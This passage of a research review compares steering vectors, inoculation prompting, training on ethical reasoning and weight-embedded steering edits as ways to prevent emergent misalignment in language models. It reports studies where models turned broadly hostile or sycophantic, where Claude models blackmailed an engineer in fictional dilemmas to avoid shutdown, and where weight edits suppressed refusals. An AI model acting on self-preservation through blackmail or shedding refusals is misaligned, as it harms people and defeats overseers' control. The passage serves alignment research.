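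Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can make emergent misalignment worse than fine-tuning does. However, their comparison was biased towards finding a large effect from steering, because they multiplied the vectors by 3 but ran the fine-tuned model with its ordinary weights. In a separate test in other layers, vectors at their natural length gave a misalignment rate of only 0.3 per cent. The tests also measured compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than the spontaneous hostility that Betley and colleagues found with open-ended questions. Fine-tuning on secure code made the model less safe in a way that the corresponding vector did not capture, so a vector can miss some of what a model has learned.

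Even so, a steering vector extracted from a fine-tuned model can generalise in the same way as that model. Subtracting the original model's activations removes what the two models have in common, but it does not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one, because the fine-tuned model learned both. Vectors computed from examples similarly pick up incidental features such as answer letters. In steering vector distillation, the transfer goes the other way, from a vector into a model's weights. Anyone who extracts a vector from a fine-tuned model should therefore test it on unrelated prompts as thoroughly as they would test the model.

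### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering but uses text instead of a vector. Before fine-tuning, the developer inserts an instruction requesting the unwanted trait into the training examples and leaves the answers unchanged. The developer then omits the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

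The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour caused by training on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. To test this, they taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. The effect was weaker in a parallel experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals.

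Inoculation does not remove the trait entirely. Some instructions about writing code could still bring out misaligned answers in the inoculated models without asking for misalignment. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that the trait can return when a prompt contradicts the inoculation instruction, copies its structure or shares its keywords. A model may therefore pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a user happens to write such a prompt.

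Inoculation prompting also requires that an instruction can bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three cases where it could not, including hate speech, which the model refused to write, and French in a cipher the model had not yet learned. In these cases, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three. Their own method, which worked in all three, trains a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, keeps it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first. Averaged over nine experiments, versions of this method best combined learning the wanted trait with avoiding the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was large.

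Preventative steering has a clearer advantage when a model already has the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues took a model they had made evil and trained it further on the same kind of data. The final evil score was 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than without protection, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation. They had drawn each inoculation instruction at random from a set of three, and a single fixed instruction works better. In a test on sycophancy, the score was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with three instructions and 5.6 on average with one. But even single instructions reduced an existing trait far less than preventative steering did. Inoculation did better on Llama 3.1 8B when the model did not yet have the trait, with an evil score of 0.9 compared with 55.8 for preventative steering.

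### Training on reasons

Developers can also change what the example answers contain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. These answers explained why the assistant rejected the unethical option. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

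Training on dilemmas very similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour there, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training data than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

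Training on a different dataset generalised better. In this dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice based on Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. The assistant never has to choose an action itself. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the original dilemmas as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas had, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered, since the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely.

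Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This material was nothing like the blackmail test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended principles, then fine-tuned both identically. The models could end up with different values, so how fine-tuning generalises also depends on what a model learned beforehand.

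None of these experiments included steering, but they affect how researchers should compare it with fine-tuning. The usual fine-tuning baseline trains on bare examples of the desired answer, sometimes just a letter. Fine-tuning on answers that explain the principle might do much better on unfamiliar inputs. However, Kutasov and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they do not fully understand why some kinds of data work better than others.

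### Steering written into the weights

A developer can also build a steering edit into a model before release, but other people may then fine-tune that model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the effect survives. If a matrix W writes Wz to the residual stream and d is a direction of length one, they replace W with

W′ = W − a·ddᵀW.

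With a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d, just as if d were projected out of that output while the model runs. A smaller positive value of a weakens the behaviour, and a negative value strengthens it.

They used such edits to suppress refusals and shorten answers in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. They compared the effect before and after this training to measure how much of it was lost. For example, the edit shortened Qwen3 14B's answers from 30.8 to 17.1 tokens on average, and supervised fine-tuning lengthened them again to 26.8. The reduction therefore shrank from 13.7 tokens to 4.0, a loss of 71 per cent. The table shows the average loss across the five models.

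| Edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing refusals | 69% | 2% |
| Shortening answers | 27% | None |

The two kinds of training used different data, so the table does not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better. About 0.1 per cent of the supervised examples contained refusals, which directly opposed the first edit, while few examples opposed shorter answers. The results also varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, three models still gave shorter answers, while the fourth model's answers returned to their original length.

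Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit to the weights, even where the original behaviour had largely returned. The models evidently recovered that behaviour in other ways, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Finding the edit still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works. The researchers advise developers to test the behaviour again after any further training. Where developers control how the model runs, the researchers recommend steering the model as it runs instead of editing its weights, because developers can then compute a new vector from the fine-tuned model.
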